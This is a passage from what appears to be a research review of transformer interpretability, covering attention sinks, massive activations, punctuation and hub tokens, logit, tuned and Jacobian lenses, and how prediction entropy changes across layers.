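None of this work tests open-ended generation. Wang and colleagues say they did not study generation or step-by-step reasoning. Cho, Inoue and colleagues studied only classification, and Gao and Gao exclude long-form tasks and tasks with many classes. The task-vector experiments go beyond classification, but their answers are very short. An essay or a conversation has no fixed set of label words, so a study of anchors there would first need a way to identify candidate tokens without assuming which ones they are.

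## Which other tokens gather attention, and do they carry information?

Most texts have no label words, but their attention maps still have dark columns, nearly always at the first token and often at full stops or line breaks. Attention maps of images have them at certain patches. Papers call many of these tokens anchors. The term can mean that later positions give the token high attention weights, or that they use information about the text held at that token. These two claims need different evidence.

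Averaging the weights a token receives from every position that can attend to it shows whether it gets high attention. It is harder to show that the token holds information, and deleting it isn't enough. For example, if many heads add the same vector from the first token whatever the text, deleting that token would ruin the model's predictions even though it held nothing about the text. A better test is to swap in the token's vector from another text, as in activation patching. If the vector carries information, it should shift the answer towards the text it came from. If the average vector from many other texts works just as well as the original, the model wasn't using any information specific to this text from that token.

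### The first token as an attention sink

An autoregressive model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the memory it needs grows with the text. An obvious saving is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

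| Keys and values kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First four tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Above the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the heads attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Four line breaks did nearly as well as the book's opening words, even though they contain nothing about the book.

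They explain this by softmax, which makes a head assign all its weight somewhere. The first token is a convenient place for the excess because every later position can attend to it. If the first token has a score of 5 and nine others have scores of 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.94 and each of the others gets 0.006. If a program discards the first token, each of the others gets 0.11, about 17 times more. The head, which was adding almost nothing, now adds the average of nine irrelevant value vectors at full weight.

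Removing the first tokens harms some models much more than others. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with the same extra token at the start of every text. Keeping that one token was enough to hold perplexity at 18.01, compared with 1,235 without it.

This extra token can't hold information about the text, because the causal mask prevents the first position from attending to later tokens. Likewise, the first word of an ordinary text may hold its own meaning, but it can't be an anchor that gathers information from other tokens.

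Whether the tokens that gather attention also carry information matters for methods that compress a long context into a few stored tokens. Wang and colleagues kept only the vectors at label words and formatting, and these partly replaced the discarded demonstrations. The streaming method of Xiao and colleagues keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, and it stayed stable over four million tokens of text. The first four tokens keep the attention weights normal, but they don't store anything from the text that has left the window, so the method doesn't lengthen the context that the model can use.

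### How very large activations make a sink

In many models, a sink's vector contains a few very large numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four such numbers among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median. The large numbers always occurred in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and lasted until about layer 30 of 32.

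In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how these large activations produce a sink. An early feed-forward block amplifies vectors pointing in one particular direction. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention block applies a fixed transformation to it, and its vector nearly always ends up pointing in that direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed the large activations when placed first.

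The next step is normalisation, which rescales each vector before attention:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries in h. Suppose d = 4 and two different tokens have the vectors (2000, 1500, 1, −1) and (2000, 1500, −3, 5). After normalisation, both are almost exactly (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0). The vectors differed only in their last two entries, which are now close to zero. Since normalisation comes before the query, key and value matrices, the two tokens have practically the same key and value in every head.

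A head can easily learn to attend to such a fixed vector and take nothing from it. Suppose its key is the sum of the first two entries, and its value is three times the first minus four times the second. For the sink, the key is 2.8 and the value is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. For an ordinary token with the vector (1, −1, 1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged, the key is 0 and the value is 7. A query that gives higher scores to larger keys will then put most of its weight on the sink, and the head will add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that this is useful in deep models because it slows the blending of information across positions.

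Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the swap test on the activations themselves. In LLaMA2-7B, they set the large activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. When they replaced the large activations with their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 per cent. The model thus needs these activations, but their values carry no information about the particular text.

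Even the dependence isn't general. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models, with these perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
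| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Substituting the average works in every row, while substituting zero has effects ranging from none to total collapse. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse.

Sinks do not need large activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. An extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained about as common. Counting the training loss only at positions beyond the first thousand or so made activations ten times as large and sinks far less common. Giving each head a gate that could shrink its output nearly eliminated both sinks and large activations without worsening perplexity. This last result is good evidence that a sink is a substitute for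 a gate, which the standard design lacks.

There is some dispute about whether a sink's value vector is merely small. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the vector also points away from those of meaningful tokens, so it can cancel some of the noise a head picks up from low-weight tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the contribution from sinks in LLaMA2-7B was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs, so it acts as a constant bias. In each account, the sink affects how much a head adds but doesn't supply facts from the text.

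### Sinks and compression in the middle layers

Large activations also explain much of the drop in matrix entropy described earlier, which researchers call a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one very long vector is enough to cause it. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. The share of the total squared length that lies along the single strongest direction is then at least:

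p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose the first token in a 100-token text has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have vectors of length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99, so more than 99.99 per cent of the total lies along one direction even if α is zero. The paper's bound then limits the matrix entropy to 0.002 bits, out of a possible 6.64.

In this example, the other 99 vectors could still point in 99 different directions. The entropy is low because one vector is much larger than the rest, so the low value doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the other tokens. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would be a useful check.

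The paper measured six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Where the first token's vector suddenly grew, matrix entropy fell (a correlation of −0.9 between the changes) and more heads used the token as a sink (a correlation of 0.58 between vector length and the share of such heads). To test whether this growth was the cause, the researchers removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. The token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85 per cent to zero. In Pythia 410M, the same kind of removal prevented the fall in entropy but left the sinks. This agrees with the training experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which sinks formed without large activations.

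From these results the paper builds an account of information flow in three phases, called Mix-Compress-Refine:

- In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention is spread widely and positions mix their information. In some models this phase lasts only one layer.
- From there to about 85 per cent of the depth, large activations create sinks, and the exchange between positions mostly stops.
- In the last layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until their lengths are closer to that of the first. In many models, heads then concentrate on particular positions, such as the current token or the one before it, and refine the prediction.

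The account fits the finding that the best layer depends on the task. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors did best when the layer was 25 to 75 per cent of the way through the model. Next-token predictions read out at each layer kept improving to the end, often most sharply in the last phase.

The ablations support the link between large activations, compression and (in most models) sinks. They don't test the purposes the account assigns to the phases, and the claim that mixing stops in the middle layers is too strong. The paper counts a head as having a sink once the first token's average weight reaches 0.3, which can leave 0.7 for other tokens. A few heads can also transfer important information while most attend to the first token. Some of the clearest transfers in this literature happen in the middle layers, including the one from a sentence to its label word that Gao and Gao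 traced in Qwen3-4B.

### Sinks that pass something on

A sink at a later position can in principle gather information, because it can attend to earlier text. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separate sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast a vector to many positions. Both look the same on an attention map, so the researchers distinguish them by the length of the value vector. If a head puts at least 95 per cent of its weight on a sink and still adds nothing, the sink's value vector can be at most about a nineteenth as long as the longest one in the text. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector everywhere.

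They found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens and uses two-way attention. The do-nothing sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers, and their value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcasting sinks were in deeper layers. Zeroing the value of a do-nothing sink hardly changed the final patch vectors, but blocking attention to it did change them. Knocking out attention to an empty token can make it look important because the freed weight moves to tokens that aren't empty.

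Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution mattered. Replacing its value with another sink's mattered much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's. Much of what these sinks broadcast may therefore be shared among them rather than specific to what each has gathered.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks in language models provide a simple tag. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens that attend to the same sink all receive the same addition, which deeper layers could use to tell one part of a prompt from another. They prove that a two-layer model can use such tags to average only the numbers after a separator. The evidence from Phi-3 is mostly pictures in which tokens cluster by the sink they attended to. They also compared methods of shrinking the model, and the version that kept its sinks gained more from examples in the prompt, though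 the method that produced it may have preserved other useful things too.

The same token can change roles with depth. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks. This effect is weak or absent in small base models. In masked diffusion models, sinks move between denoising steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking the strongest sinks in such models caused only minor losses. These models use two-way attention, so the first token lacks the advantage it has in causal models, where it is visible from every position and other tokens are not.

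### Full stops as a store of context

A full stop is a plausible place for a model to summarise a sentence, because it comes after the sentence's words and has little meaning of its own to preserve. Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that punctuation marks gather information about sentiment. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need punctuation for simple logic. They fine-tuned three small models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown, and the models answered 93 to 96 per cent correctly.

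Researchers zeroed the vectors at the full stops and the question mark, one layer at a time, to see whether the model needs them. They also zeroed everything else to see whether those vectors alone are enough. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, one of 24 in DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and none in Gemma-2 2B.

In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. This is not very striking, because the question comes at the end of the prompt, so the model presumably produces its answer from the question mark's position. Any token in that position would become necessary and sufficient near the top of the network. More interestingly, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers, and keeping only the full stops in layer 7 still gave high accuracy.

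Zeroing also can't distinguish stored content from a constant that the model depends on, as the large activations showed. Chauhan and colleagues therefore also replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from a different text, then asked a question about that other text. If the vector carries content, moving it from "Ben is purple." to "Dave is nice." should make the model answer that Ben is purple. DeepSeek gave the other text's answer in just over 20 per cent of cases for swaps in most layers, but in about 60 per cent for a swap in layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had almost no effect in Gemma.

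In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the sentence stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop worked best, as one would expect if the content had moved from the words to the full stop. This is the best evidence here that punctuation can store context, though only in small models, on one task and in a narrow band of layers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows may rely more on summaries stored in punctuation, but the three models differ in too many ways to test this.

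Full stops also seem to play different roles in different models. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text often has the large activations that make it a sink, and normalisation then hides most of whatever else its vector holds. In GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found large activations only at the first token, so full stops can carry content.

### Hub tokens and pruning in vision-language models

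Vision-language models turn an image into hundreds of tokens, so it is useful to find the important ones and drop the rest. *FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. In the encoder's early layers, patches attend mainly to their neighbours and to the CLS token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In deeper layers, nearly all patches attend to the same few patches, which the paper calls hub tokens.

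Researchers have concluded from attention maps that the CLS token relays information between distant patches, treating the position to which each token gives the most weight as its source. The evidence for the relay tokens discussed earlier was stronger because it came from experiments that blocked the routes through them. Some of the patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token also have small value vectors and little similarity to the image as a whole, so they may be sinks.

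FlowCut, the pruning method, takes this into account. It scores each patch by its attention and its similarity to the CLS token, multiplied by the length of its value vector:

score = (attention share + similarity share) × ‖v‖₁

It also averages the scores over layers and removes tokens gradually. LLaVA-1.5-7B normally receives 576 image tokens. With 192 of them, it kept 100.2 per cent of its average score on 12 benchmarks, and with 64 it kept 96.0 per cent. With 64 tokens, its score on GQA, a test of questions about the contents of images, fell from 61.9 to 55.6, but its score on science questions barely changed (69.5 to 69.1), possibly because many of those questions hardly depend on the image.

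The more useful result for our purposes compares ways of choosing 128 tokens. The scores are from POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image:

| How the tokens were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Attention in a single layer | 76.6 |
| Attention, similarity and value length in a single layer | 82.0 |
| Attention accumulated over layers, pruned at a single layer | 83.7 |
| Full method | 85.2 |
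| No pruning | 85.9 |

Attention in one layer was thus the worst predictor of which tokens the model depends on. Adding the other two measures recovered more than half of the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly found that vector lengths improved on raw attention weights.

Pruning is still a weak test of whether hub tokens carry information. As with a knockout that has no effect, the answer may stay the same after a patch is removed because a neighbouring patch held the same information. The encoder has also mixed the patches through many layers before FlowCut finishes pruning, so the remaining tokens may hold information from the dropped ones. That would make them anchors in the full sense, but the benchmark scores can't distinguish this from redundancy. The comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much the choice of tokens matters. A more direct test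 would be to replace one image's hub tokens with another's and see which image the model describes.

The table sets these tokens beside label words, for which the swap tests were the most thorough:

| Token | Attention received | Evidence of content | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of an autoregressive model | Very high in middle layers | None from the rest of the text, which it can't attend to | Line breaks as substitutes; averages in place of large activations |
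| Broadcasting sinks in vision transformers | High in certain heads | A sizeable shared vector, perhaps not specific to the image | Zeroing and swapping values |
| Full stops | High in some models | Moderate in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, little in Gemma | Zeroing and swapping vectors |
| Hub tokens in vision encoders | High in deep layers | Indirect | Pruning |
| Label words | High in deep layers | Strong for the label's name and the example's class | Swapping keys and values |

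## How can a prediction be read from a middle layer?

To measure how certain a model is at layer 12, a researcher has to turn that layer's vector into probabilities. Researchers call a method for doing this a lens, and two lenses can produce very different probabilities from the same vector.

### The logit lens

The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. Before applying the output head W to the vector h from a lower layer, it rescales h with the model's final normalisation:

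logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Logits are the scores that go into the softmax. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, predictions read from the early layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses of the right kind of word. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction often ranked near the top.

Reading a prediction from a middle layer might not work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its final predictions would be unchanged, but every reading in between would be meaningless. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

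The residual stream also shows what the lens leaves out. If Fₖ is what layer k adds at this position, the model's actual scores, starting from the vector h after layer l of L, are:

scores = W · norm(h + Fₗ₊₁ + … + F_L)

The logit lens drops every F, so it treats the later layers as if they added nothing. This can mislead even when the later layers make the same change to the scores on every prompt. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the vector at layer 20 gives "the" a score of 4 and "France" a score of 3, and that the later layers always subtract 3 from the score for "the". The model will predict "France", but the lens at layer 20 will give "the".

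### How far off the readings were

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, looked for constant errors of this kind. They compared the lens's distribution, averaged over many texts, with the model's final distribution, averaged the same way. These averages can match even when the lens is wrong about individual texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, however, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, a typical token gets about a sixteenth of the probability it should have. For comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits.

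Anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that someone could have predicted, so Belrose and colleagues argue that one can't treat the sequence of readings as a belief that changes in response to evidence.

In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token itself. Given "Paris is the capital of", for example, the top prediction at the last position would be "of".

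These models date from 2021 and 2022, and the failures varied between models, so the figures don't carry over to current ones. Predictions read from the middle layers are still less reliable, though. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to questions with the answers A and B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word instead of either letter.

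Part of the trouble is representational drift, meaning that the same information can lie along different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the vectors at each layer, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The matrices were less alike for layers that were further apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. In Pythia 12B, two vector entries with very high variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those entries excluded, the drift was smooth.

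### The tuned lens

Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a small learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The matrix A maps the layer's directions to those of the final layer, and the vector b accounts for what the later layers add on average. In the example above, b alone could correct the reading by subtracting 3 from the score of "the". The model's own weights stay fixed.

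Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL divergence D(P‖Q) over many texts, where P is the model's final distribution and Q is the lens's reading. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and could train the lenses for a whole model in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Texas" to our prompt, but its vector at layer 20 contains traces of "France" that no later layer uses. A lens trained on the true text might pick up those traces and output "France", and we would attribute to the model a prediction it never made. Training the lens to match the model's output does not reward it for using those traces.

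The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity in every model family tested. Its readings also varied less between independently trained models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gain. Decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 5 to 8 per cent with the raw output head and 30 to 36 per cent with a learned linear lens. One circuit seemed to begin only at layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, but the learned lens showed it starting six layers earlier. The layer at which a prediction "appears" therefore depends partly on the lens.

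### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A trained lens might rely on information that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

First, they searched for the direction that changed the lens's reading most when they set the vector's component along it to its average value. They then looked for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed the same directions from the model's hidden vectors and measured how much its final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model. Even the directions that affected the lens least had some effect on the model, which is plausible because later layers can use information in ways that a single linear map can't.

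The second test was whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the vector. A change that makes "dog" more likely in the lens's reading should also make it more likely in the model's output. The vector's content along the ten most important directions was replaced with content from another text, and the resulting changes in log-probabilities were compared between the lens and the model. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

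Some agreement is expected, since training makes the lens imitate the model, and these are small models. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, provide a check that doesn't depend on the lens's own directions. They used the tuned lens to find the first layer where the top four tokens were the four answer letters for multiple-choice questions, or where the top two were "positive" and "negative" for sentiment questions.

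They then copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question, one layer at a time. The model still answered with a letter when the copy was made at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made at a late one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch came at about the layer the lens had predicted. The prediction failed in Llama3-8B because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, was among the top readings and pushed the lens's estimate to a later layer.

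### What a reading means

A prediction read from a middle layer shows what a linear map and the output head can extract from a vector at that layer. Barez and colleagues point out that the extracted information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

A vector can also hold information that the model uses later but that doesn't look like a prediction of the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines the logit lens with activation patching. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens reading at "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower", so the lens was picking up facts about the subject. Copying this vector into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the lens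 had ranked "France" higher.

In a similar case from the original post, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. At the position where the model predicted the repetition, "plasma" became the top-ranked prediction only in the very last layers. The word had remained available to the model throughout, and at its first occurrence the lens still ranked it fairly high in later layers, although it was the input there and not the next token.

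Another problem with the tuned lens is that its training rewards it for anticipating the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using prompts with a known intermediate step. In one prompt, the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The logit lens showed fragments of words below 58 per cent of the model's depth, and "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower.

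Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens revealed fewer of the intermediate steps than the logit lens. It revealed almost none in two sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Matching the final output more closely can therefore make a lens worse at showing the steps that led to it.

### Early layers: a reading or an average?

Gupta and colleagues found that in the first few layers, the tuned lens's top readings were mostly very common words, while the logit lens's mostly came from outside the thousand most common tokens. They attribute the logit lens result to that lens failing in early layers, since most of the vocabulary lies outside the top thousand.

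They also tested whether the common words came from the way the tuned lens was trained. For Pythia-6.9B, they trained a new lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut to a thousandth of its usual value. "The" was still the second most frequent top reading in the early layers. They conclude that the early vectors themselves favour common words.

Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix A had almost no effect, and removing b made the tuned lens's readings nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's whole improvement over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every text. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use its input at these depths.

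A tuned lens may favour common words because of how it is trained. If it can extract nothing useful from the vector, it minimises the average KL divergence by always giving the average of the model's final distributions, which common words dominate. Gupta and colleagues took it as a good sign that the tuned lens's average probabilities matched the final layer's, but a lens that always gave this average would match them too.

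Their experiment with "the" is harder to explain this way, because a constant reading fitted to the altered loss should have given the word much less probability. The two studies also used different models, so each study's conclusion may hold for the models it used. Measuring how much the early readings vary from text to text could test this.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose another lens, which measures how a vector affects what the model writes. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change in the vector at position t would change the final vector at position t′. They average it over positions t′ ≥ t and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

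J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words the vector tends to make the model output at some point, not necessarily next. On the Mars prompt, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It found more intermediate steps than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. In tasks with several steps, removing its direction for an intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that word.

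This lens is poorly suited to measuring prediction entropy, however, because the entropy of its readings doesn't measure uncertainty about the next token. Its readings were the furthest of the three lenses' from the model's next-token distribution, and even the uncorrected logit lens was closer through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the lens isn't meant to anticipate the output.

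Averaging can also hide effects that vary between texts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any single text. They show that how strongly a direction registers in the lens is the product of the average size of its effect, how steady the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across texts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "France" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. Its average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't register it, even though it changes the score in every text.

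*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the J++-lens, a later refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that tries to reduce the noise in this average. It sorts vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages using weights chosen so that the lens shows known intermediate steps. For example, when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The result depends on which labelled questions the researchers use to choose the weights.

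In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, an outside reader expects the Jacobian lens to have some practical uses, such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also limits. Barez and colleagues add that the lens reads single tokens, so a concept like "photoperiodism" might show up only as "photo".

### What calibration does to entropy

Entropy is more sensitive to the choice of lens than the top token is, because it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Take the vocabulary of four tokens from earlier and multiply every score by the same number:

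| Scores of "France", "Europe", "Texas", "fashion" | Probability of "France" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.58 | 1.60 bits |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.86 bits |
| 8, 4, 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.16 bits |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the entropy falls by a factor of ten. If the rows were readings from three successive layers, the model's prediction would seem to become nearly certain without any change in the ranking.

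The scale of the scores is meaningful at the last layer because training fits the output probabilities to real text, which it doesn't do for a logit-lens reading at layer 12. The final normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so a longer vector doesn't automatically give a sharper reading. But at attention sinks, normalisation shrinks all but a few very large entries, which also shrinks any score differences that depend on the smaller entries. *Lapras* (2026) makes the dependence on scale explicit by dividing the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. Setting τ to 2 would turn the middle row of the table into the top one.

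Ali and colleagues defend their use of entropy by showing that it tracks the number of candidate tokens, where the candidates are the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.6. In two Llama and two Gemma models, changes in entropy between layers had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the size of this set. But rescaling affects both quantities, and in the table the top row has two candidates while the middle row has one. We therefore can't use this check to distinguish a miscalibrated lens from a real narrowing of the options.

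The tuned lens is better calibrated because the KL divergence penalises both overconfident and underconfident readings. High entropy at layer 12 means only that a linear readout can't yet predict the model's output. The model's later layers may still be able to extract the answer from the same vector without any new information.

Even so, most recent studies of entropy across layers use the plain logit lens. Ali and colleagues use it partly because it needs no training and works on any model. *TriLens* (2026) and *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) use it to detect errors and attacks. *TriLens* reads the output of each attention and feed-forward part as well as the residual stream, applying the model's final normalisation each time. *LLM Microscope* (2025) computes entropy with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025)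 uses the tuned lens to study how uncertainty affects predictions across layers.

The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found little change in its results, though it describes this check as exploratory. But its measure was based on the scores of a positive and a negative label, and rescaling can change the entropy a good deal without changing how two scores compare. For a claim about entropy, the obvious check is to compute the same curve with both lenses.

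## Does a model's prediction become more certain with depth?

Barez and colleagues say that lens readings are usually diffuse in the early layers and narrow towards the final output in the later ones. The exceptions include whole families of models. In most models researchers have measured, prediction entropy is lower at the last layer than in the middle, but it often rises before it falls, and its final value depends on the text.

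### Entropy curves by model family

Ali and colleagues tested twelve models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model an empty prompt, let it generate text, and averaged the logit-lens entropy at each layer over the generated tokens. As mentioned earlier, entropy fell steadily with depth in GPT models, while in Llama models it rose, plateaued and then dropped in the late layers.

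The shape of the entropy curve depends more on the model's family than on its size. Models of the same family followed similar curves when entropy was plotted against relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 lines up with layer 16 of 32. A simple classifier that compares a curve with its three nearest neighbours identified the family with an F1 score of 0.98. It identified the size class with a score of 0.96, so size also has some effect on the shape.

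The entropy curve also depends on the task. Ali and colleagues asked six models to continue a short story, count its words or name its main idea. A similar classifier could tell the three tasks apart from the entropy values alone, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98. Researchers should therefore state the task when they make claims about convergence.

In newer and larger models, entropy mostly rises and then falls with depth. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found this pattern in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, entropy fell around the middle of the network, much earlier than the late drop in the Llama models that Ali and colleagues studied. Hu calculated entropy from only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This caps entropy at 8 bits and probably understates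 it for the flattest distributions.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured the entropy of predictions across layers in QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, while it solved mathematics problems. Entropy was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last layer. They sampled only five of the model's 64 layers, so their results show that entropy falls late but not exactly where.

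Another experiment tested whether the fall in entropy comes from training or from the architecture. Pythia-1B was given the average of several random tokens' vectors as input. In the trained model, entropy dropped sharply in the final layers, however many tokens were averaged. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum in every layer. Across checkpoints saved during training, the final-layer entropy started near the maximum and decreased gradually. Training therefore produces the fall. But because the inputs were meaningless mixtures, the result also shows that the model can concentrate probability on a few tokens even when the input gives little basis for predicting them.

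### Does the model need the rise in entropy?

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as expansion, in which the model's set of candidates for the next token grows, and a fall as pruning, in which the set shrinks. They found that entropy correlates with the number of candidates, but this can't rule out a miscalibrated lens. They also found that neighbouring layers share many of their candidates, so the lens isn't producing an unrelated list at each layer.

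One experiment tested whether the layers that raise entropy matter more than those that lower it, by removing layers while six models answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, the experiment identified the layers where entropy rose most and those where it fell most. Removing a layer meant setting its contribution to the residual stream to zero. The experiment compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random layers.

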